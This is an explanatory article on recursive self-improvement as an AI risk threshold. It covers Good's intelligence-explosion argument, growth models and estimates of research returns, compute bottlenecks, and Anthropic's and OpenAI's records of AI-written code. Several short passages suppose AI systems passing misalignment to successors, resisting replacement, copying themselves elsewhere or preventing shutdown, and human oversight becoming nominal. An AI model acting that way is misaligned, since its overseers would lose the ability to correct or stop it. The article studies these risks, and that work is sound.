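# Recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic-risk threshold in AI development

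## What recursive self-improvement means and why it is called a threshold

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. The British statistician I. J. Good developed the idea around 1960. For the next fifty years it circulated mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Academics largely ignored it, which the philosopher David Chalmers called a shame in *The Singularity* (2010). AI companies now plan for it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own progress toward RSI in *When AI builds itself*.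 It says "we are not there yet" but warns that RSI could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

RSI is easily confused with two related terms. Automated AI research is broader and means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI research and engineering, with or without human direction. An intelligence explosion is a possible result of RSI, in which AI improving AI causes a rapid rise in AI capability, with years of progress in months or less. RSI might instead proceed at an ordinary pace.

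### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company building the most capable AI models of its time. Each model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random values, feeds the network enormous amounts of text, and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the text a little better each time. Further training rewards the network for solving problems and for behaving as the developer wishes. Developers then find out what they have made largely by testing it. Because developers choose the training process but the process determines the model's aims, the result can be misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

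Before a company commits to a big training run, its staff repeat a cycle of small experiments. Someone proposes an idea, such as a new way to filter the data. Someone writes the code, tests it on a small model and decides from the results whether to continue. Successful ideas go into the large run, which engineers monitor for crashes, and the finished model then goes through evaluations of its abilities and safety. Every step requires compute, the computing hardware and running time that developers use to train AI models, run them and carry out experiments.

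Toner and colleagues rank the parts of AI development roughly by how hard each looks to automate. Software and hardware engineering looks easiest, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation (proposing experiments and interpreting their results), and finally strategy, which means setting directions and priorities for the whole effort. AI systems have been advancing from the easiest work upward, and they help most with coding. They also filter training data and grade other models' answers, jobs that once needed human judgement. One company employee told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in data to May 2026. Claude could match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but fell well short of them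 in choosing what to aim for.

Compute is a different sort of obstacle. An AI can help design chips and manage a cluster of them, but someone still has to manufacture the chips and supply the electricity. Automated researchers also need chips to run on, so they compete for hardware with the experiments they propose.

### From tool to builder

It helps to separate three stages, although a real company will straddle them.

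In the tool stage, people do the research and AI speeds up parts of it. Anthropic's staff began at this stage, copying short snippets of code from a chatbot into a text editor. In the directed stage, AI does most of the work while people choose the problems and judge the results. An Anthropic experiment published in April 2026 was a small example. People chose an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric. A team of Claude agents then designed every experiment. In the closed loop, AI systems build their successor on their own. Anthropic's timeline dates this stage "20XX?".

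Automated AI research covers all of these stages, while RSI in the strict sense is only the closed loop. Using the two terms interchangeably causes much confusion. A claim that AI "is already improving itself" may mean only that programmers have good tools. Some observers quoted by Toner and colleagues see the whole development that way, comparing it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. The comparison fits the tool stage well but the directed stage less well because, according to the workshop's participants, new models take on a new part of their users' job with each release, which spreadsheets do not.

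The boundary between the directed stage and the closed loop is less clear in practice than on paper. If a research manager approves every proposal from an AI system because she can no longer follow the reasoning behind it, she is directing the work only formally. The loop has in effect closed, though an organisation chart would still show her in charge.

### Editing oneself and training a successor

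"Self-improvement" suggests a program that rewrites its own code. Early writers often had something like this in mind, and theorists have designed such systems. Chalmers mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" of 2003, which nobody had implemented when he wrote. In a 2008 post, *Hard Takeoff*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that rewriting source code would not be enough, and that an AI would have to understand how to do AI theory as human researchers do. A commenter objected that the code of a working AI would probably be short and already well optimised, and that the "mind" would come out of a learning process. The commenter's description fits today's models, whose abilities are in their weights and change little when the surrounding code is tidied.

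When companies discuss RSI now, they mostly mean one model running the process that trains another. Each training run takes time and compute, which limits how short a cycle can be. The new model is a separate object, so people can test it before they let it do anything. It also may not share the aims of the model that trained it. If a model with slightly wrong aims designs its successor's training, the error may pass on or grow. Anthropic lists one possible outcome in which rare misalignment compounds from one generation to the next until people lose control.

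In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. As a practical fix, he suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This fix would sacrifice some safety, since a machine's reluctance to build its replacement would be one of the few natural brakes on recursive self-improvement.

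### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Turing voiced the worry before he did. In 1951, Turing warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that people would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Good added a mechanism in a 1962 chapter, in which people educate a machine of genius level, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a better one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

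The version everyone quotes is from 1965, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on. The result is an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.
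5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 1 was contested at the time. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one that cost twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. Step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows from it and the definition.

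The argument depends almost entirely on step 4. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if each gain in intelligence produces a comparable gain in the ability to design the next machine. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising place to challenge the argument. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in one generation yields only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Recursive self-improvement would then continue forever without an explosion, because the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. The argument also has a gap between "could" and "would", since a system able to build a better successor might not do so. Chalmers calls the possible reasons defeaters, and they include disasters, a lack of inclination to build the next system, and people actively preventing it.

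Good's machine beats people at everything, which is more than the argument needs. Chalmers points out that the recursion requires only some capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming ability, and that it could in principle start in a system well below human level overall. This is why AI companies watch skill at AI research in particular. Good's machine would by definition also excel at biology and persuasion, but a system that excels at AI research might not.

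People often omit the proviso in step 5 when they quote the passage, as Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good relied on the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than assuming that they would already know. But anyone who takes its advice is already trusting it, so the machine must be docile before people have a method for making it docile. Developers who hope that AI systems will solve the alignment of their successors face the same difficulty.

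Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Later writers mostly worked on step 4. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated it as a question about returns, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies away, but if it leads to more than one, the reaction sustains itself and grows. Much of the appeal of the word "threshold" comes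 from examples like this, in which a small change in one number leads to quite different behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), described the rate of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, highlights the "crossover", the point at which much of that effort comes from the AI itself. Bostrom concluded that a fast or medium-paced rise was likely, but he did not rule out a slow one.

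### What the word "threshold" claims

Regulators and companies also use "threshold" more narrowly to mean a stated level of ability that triggers new safeguards. People who call RSI itself a threshold are usually making three claims, which later sections test separately.

The speed claim is that AI progress becomes much faster once AI does the research. The intervention claim is that people lose the ability to understand, correct or stop what is happening. The irreversibility claim is that nobody can undo the change. People often conflate these claims. Toner and colleagues cite a warning by leaders in the field about "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", which combines the intervention and irreversibility claims.

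Speed without loss of intervention is easy enough to describe. In one scenario from the Georgetown workshop, the "expanding pie", AI takes over task after task and research may move very rapidly, but further progress keeps requiring some new contribution that only people can make, so they stay at the centre. Fermi's reactor is a physical example. Its neutron count doubled every two minutes, and after 28 minutes the team shut it down. (Yudkowsky is careful to add that uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out, as an AI with aims of its own might.)

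People could also lose the ability to intervene even if progress stays slow. Toner and colleagues describe two ways automation weakens human control. Faster progress leaves people less time to notice trouble and respond. Even without faster progress, oversight declines as AI systems do more of the work and produce less that people can read and check. A company could automate almost all of its research, see its progress level off, and still have no staff who understand how its newest model was developed.

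Losing control does not have to be permanent, either. A developer might lose track of its automated research for some weeks, discover this, switch off the machines and go back to an older model whose weights it had kept. That works only if the newer system has neither copied itself elsewhere nor found a way to prevent the shutdown, so the claim of irreversibility needs its own support. That claim can also be true when the other two claims are false. Once a developer publishes a method for automating research, or a model's weights, no one can recall them, even if progress has not sped up and every system still follows instructions.

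The claims may also come true at different stages. Progress could speed up sharply in the directed stage, long before any AI builds its successor alone. Human review could become a formality at about the same time, if AI systems write code faster than people can read it. Someone who waits for the closed loop before acting is therefore assuming that people will still be able to intervene then.

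## Estimating whether AI-run research would keep speeding up

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length over step 4 of Good's argument, the runaway chain of better machines, in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Experts still disagree along much the same lines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement". He thought that an AI able to improve its own thinking would break with every earlier pattern of growth, and that one project might go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability in weeks or less. Hanson answered that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, which firms copy and trade, so one project is unlikely to leave the rest of the world behind. He suggested in a 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*, that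 intelligent machines might make the world economy double every few weeks, but he doubted that a single program in a single laboratory could do this alone.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had measurements of AI research. Economists have since adapted a standard model of innovation to the question, combining Yudkowsky's feedback loop with the kind of historical evidence Hanson preferred.

### The growth model

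Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduce the idea with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the strategic consequences of AI. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of hardware and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last, and progress can slow even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months.

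If the number of papers required rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doublings keep getting faster only if the number of papers required grows by less than a factor of two each time.

The general version is an equation:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · R^λ

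Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work of a given quality a fixed amount of compute yields, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research input and k is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a research team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks. λ measures how well research divides among more workers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

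Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k · A^(−β) · R^λ. When people do the research, this rate stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. So during steady growth, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input equals λ/β, which is the returns parameter, r. An r of 2 means that software efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research input doubles.

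If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement raises the growth rate if r is above 1 and lowers it if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) assumes that r is exactly 1 by making the rate of improvement proportional to capability, and describes its assumptions as conservative. They are conservative compared with assuming that growth accelerates, but if r were even slightly below 1, the growth rate would fall over time.

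Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic. With r = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite, at about 7.7 times the length of the first (1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …). With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the total time grows without limit. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

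| r (with β = 1) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until efficiency has doubled ten times | Months until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 121 | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 60 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 35 | 46 |
| 1.4 | 0.76 | 23 | 25 |

With an r of 1.2, progress accelerates more slowly than the word "explosion" suggests. A thousandfold gain takes almost three years, by which time doublings come only four times as fast as at the start. The value of r determines only whether progress accelerates. How sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so two studies can estimate the same r and still predict different speeds.

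The equation describes what happens after full automation, but reaching full automation could itself cause a jump in research capacity. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI's hardware can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the hardware could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. Forethought points out that early systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, so that ten million copies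 would do the work of only a few thousand people.

After a large jump, software would still improve substantially even if r were below 1. In Forethought's example, the jump shortens the first doubling to one month and r is 0.7. (Forethought sets λ, rather than β, to 1, which makes each doubling take 35 percent longer than the last.) The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows throughout, the software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

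### Why the curve must bend

No real process would follow the r = 1.2 case to infinity, because the formula assumes that r stays constant forever and that every improvement is put to use instantly. A given chip can do only so much useful work, so r must eventually fall below 1. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can improve it by more than a factor of two. Some problems must also be solved one after another, no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models mostly on growth of a few percent a year, which is a weak basis for predicting what happens when software doubles every month.

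Training adds a delay, since a frontier run can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the cycle by improving a model after its main training, or by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. In Forethought's example, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and developers use a factor of three to shorten the run and a factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Nobody knows how many times developers could repeat this.

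Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, that growth that speeds up in proportion to what has already grown usually turns into an S-shaped curve well before the mathematical singularity. The effect depends on when the curve bends. A speed-up that ended after two doublings would hardly matter, whereas twenty doublings would be a millionfold gain. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden measured AI progress against the recent pace from hardware and software together. They guessed a 60 percent chance that software gains alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and only about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one.

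### Hardware as a bottleneck

The model so far leaves out the compute that experiments need, and a million AI researchers sharing one company's chips might spend most of their time in a queue. Economists model this with a function that combines labour L and compute K. With equal weights, and both inputs set to 1 at today's levels, research input is

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows and R approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Unlimited labour then raises research speed at most 2-fold when σ is 0.5, and 32-fold when σ is 0.83. Davidson reads the latter ceiling off a graph as about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute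 Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

These ceilings depend heavily on the weight given to compute. Raising it from half to three quarters lowers them to 1.3 and 4.2. The formula with equal weights is also symmetrical, so it implies that unlimited compute with an unchanged staff would speed up research by no more than the same factor. That is a strange result, because the compute used for notable models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010, and many researchers credit that growth for much of the field's progress.

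Software progress can still accelerate briefly when research input has a ceiling. If λ and β both equal 1, the ceiling is 32-fold, and AI labour is unlimited from the first day, efficiency at first grows 32 times as fast as today. But research input can rise no further and ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate halves with each doubling of efficiency and returns to today's pace after five doublings. If a doubling now takes six months, those five would take a little over eight months instead of thirty. That is an intelligence explosion by the usual definition, even though it soon ends. With a 2-fold ceiling, only one doubling would come faster than today, and it would arrive less than two months early.

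Better software might raise the ceiling by reducing the compute that experiments need. Forethought observes that if someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment on that scale. This helps only if experiments of that size remain informative. If researchers must test ideas near the scale of the largest models, and those models grow with every gain in efficiency, the number of tests they can run does not rise. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which is evidence that small experiments are useful. It is much less clear that researchers can tell from a small run whether a new method will work at full size.

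Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when the growth model produces an explosion for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r must exceed 2, because research input rises only with the square root of efficiency. If σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find that implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any AI.

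Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have bought much more compute per employee. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they found a σ of 2.58, which suggests easy substitution. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, reasoning that useful experiments need more compute as models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in their economic model, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra research labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

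Neither estimate is very reliable. From a single report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. The higher estimate relies on raw compute, but if that were the right measure, accounting for model size should not have changed the result, and it did so completely. Whitfill has since added that σ may fall as AI labour becomes abundant, in which case progress would accelerate explosively for a while and then die down.

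### Amdahl's law and the tasks that remain

Some research tasks may be hard to automate however much hardware is available. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, can be used to calculate how much those tasks would limit the overall speed-up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can take over the work that filled 90 of them. Even if AI did its part instantly, people would still need 10 days for theirs, so the project could go at most ten times as fast. If AI did its part ten times as fast as people, the project would take 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times.

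If AI automates 90 percent of research time and the remaining work takes as long as before, research can become at most 10 times faster. Automating 99 percent raises that limit to 100 times, and automating everything removes it. Automating the last few tasks therefore increases speed far more than automating the same number earlier. A list of automated tasks is a poor guide to speed unless it includes how long each task used to take and which tasks had to wait for others.

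The 10 days need not stay fixed, because people whom AI has freed from the other work can move to the part that remains. But extra staff do little for a task that one person must think through from start to finish. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) considers how productive AI is at its tasks and how severe the bottlenecks are, as well as the share of tasks it performs. Coordination is also a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research input depends on whichever is scarcer, workers or methods for dividing up work and combining the results. The shortage of workers has usually been the tighter limit, but it might not be with millions of AI researchers.

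Partial automation can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If the compute needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI is good at improving only one of them, the total falls quickly at first. Once the improved process uses almost no compute, improving it further saves little, and progress stalls until AI learns to improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and least with designing new architectures. So a few months of accelerating progress would be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

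### What the historical data say about r

The most widely used estimates of r come from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in a field. Forethought reports their central estimates as 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), 1.1 for linear programming, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems called Boolean satisfiability. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant to frontier AI, but the estimate for that field ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, so the data do not settle whether r is above 1 even there.

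Forethought then raises these figures because they leave out gains from better prompting, added tools and training after the main run, and because they mostly measure more efficient ways to achieve existing abilities and miss new ones. Each omission might double r, which brings Forethought's best guess to about 1 to 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers could experiment on fast-growing hardware, while AI researchers would have a fixed amount. These adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the estimates they adjust.

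Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three areas of AI research, measuring input by the number of people publishing in each. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third interval excludes a fizzle. Chan and colleagues average the central values to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

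The λ of 1.40 in that calculation is oddly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2.6, but duplicated effort should keep that multiple below 2. Whitfill and Wu's model does not allow a λ above 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The conclusion still holds, but the timing depends on a parameter that the data barely constrain.

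A more serious doubt is that software and hardware improved together, so a statistical method may count gains that depended on bigger computers as the work of researchers. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps a great deal at large scale but rather little at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until they match the available training compute. In that case, past data could yield an r well above 1 even though AI-run research on fixed hardware would stall. More data of the same kind would not remove this doubt, because hardware was growing throughout the period.

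The estimates also use training efficiency, the compute needed to produce a model of given ability. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on running efficiency, which may have different returns. The estimates of r may also be too low, because many mediocre researchers may not match one brilliant one, in which case gains in ability are worth more than the model's headcount suggests. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, conclude that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. Based on published evidence, an r slightly above 1 is a reasonable central guess for the past, but on fixed hardware r could plausibly be above or below 1.

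### Has the acceleration already begun?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would speed up today if the supply of people and chips stopped growing, a question that does not depend on full automation. They call such a speedup self-sustaining acceleration. It requires a gain in efficiency to produce enough capability, and that capability to produce enough extra research, for the next gain to come faster.

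Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The returns to research are roughly 1, because efficiency and research inputs, this time including compute, have both been tripling every year. For acceleration to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 percent per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI had made the company's staff four times as productive, as they estimated, research effort would have risen by only 9 percent per point, and their estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but that the figure is rising.

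This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of annual growth in efficiency. Estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the scale of the models and how much of the development process the estimate covers. At tenfold, the required gain falls to about 7 percent per point, which is below the 9 percent average. At 2.5-fold, one estimate for frontier models, it rises to about 18 percent. Because the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones did.

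All of these calculations hold hardware fixed, but AI companies spend their growing revenue on more chips. This hardware loop is slower than the software loop because factories and power supplies take years to build, but it means that AI progress would not end if the software loop fizzled out. Hardware growth could also slow if investors or the wider economy can no longer pay for ever larger data centres.

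### Why experts read the same evidence in opposite ways

In an August 2025 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (hardware and software gains combined) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. The Georgetown workshop, held a month earlier with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, suggests that better evidence may not narrow such gaps.

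Toner and colleagues found that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected a plateau with AI still short of human performance in some important areas. They often misunderstood each other because they pictured automation differently. In the explosive picture, AI at first makes research perhaps 20 percent more productive, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times more productive, and overcomes each bottleneck as it appears. In the fizzle picture, AI takes over the work in much the same way, but the results are too small to drive further gains. Other participants thought in terms of Amdahl's law, or of an "expanding pie" in which further progress always needs people.

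People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away evidence that seems to count against them. When the workshop took place, frontier models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that performance would leap once they improved. The growing share of research tasks that AI can perform is also open to both interpretations. Those who expect fast progress think each automated task helps to automate the next. Sceptics think these tasks are unusually easy to describe and grade, so completing them faster only means that research reaches a bottleneck sooner. If nobody has run into a bottleneck yet, it may not exist, or research may not have reached it.

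Part of the difficulty is that accelerating and slowing growth look similar at first. With β at 1 and a first doubling of six months, software efficiency after one year would be 3.7 times its starting value if r were 0.8, 4 times if r were 1, and 4.5 times if r were 1.2. Epoch AI's 95 percent interval for the doubling time of language models' training efficiency is 5 to 14 months, far too wide to distinguish these cases. By the time the difference is clear, much of the time to respond to accelerating growth will have passed.

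The camps also disagree about how a speed-up in AI research would affect the world outside the laboratory. Some participants thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need expensive new data, or slow trial and error, in every new field. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones, so both camps could be right about different things.

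Some evidence would still be hard to dismiss. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress, which would directly measure how much each one limits research. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, which outsiders can mostly only guess at now.

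## Reading the companies' records of how much research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures from inside their own research in 2026, so outsiders now have less to guess at. These records describe what happens when a company's staff give AI models real work, which tests of the models miss. A time horizon, for example, describes what a model can do under test conditions. It is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take.

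Most of the published figures count activity, and several steps separate activity from better AI. Extra code has to be useful, and it has to raise researchers' total output, which also depends on work other than coding. That extra output then has to produce more discoveries, even if the company has no more hardware to test them on. Gains usually shrink at each step, so a large increase in activity may lead to only a small improvement in AI.

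### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI in April 2026, according to the article *RSI Is the New AGI*.

The 80 percent figure is probably a little low as a measure of authorship. Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines it does not credit to Claude came from automatic tools rather than people. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. Claude's share is nearly useless for measuring speed, because it can rise without any increase in output. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and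 now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, the total is still 100.

Anthropic's other figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code, and climbed faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. Together, the two figures imply that engineers may also be merging up to 1.6 times as much code that Claude did not write as in 2024. The increase more likely reflects gaps in the tracking than people typing more, since one employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

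Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines and ignores their quality. The company does not reward staff for writing more lines, but AI may still inflate the count by using more lines to do the same job. It also makes code so easy to produce that people ask for things they would never have written by hand. METR researcher Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR's staff, such as a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

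Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. But engineers can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, so human review has become a bottleneck at the company. The volume of code has also risen far beyond Anthropic. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their work, received about a billion saved changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. The rate rose about 14-fold, but few people would conclude that the world's software is improving that much faster.

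### What staff believe about their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's definition or their own biases, and earlier research by METR showed that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

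That research, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not look useful merely by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

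Tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts had also wrongly predicted savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The slowdown is poor evidence about Anthropic in 2026. The tools dated from early 2025, only 44 percent of participants had used the main one before, and the programmers already knew their projects extremely well. The more lasting finding is the gap of almost 40 percentage points between the programmers' estimates of how the tools affected their speed and the measured effect. If skilled programmers can misjudge whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, a poll result of "four times" could be far from the true figure.

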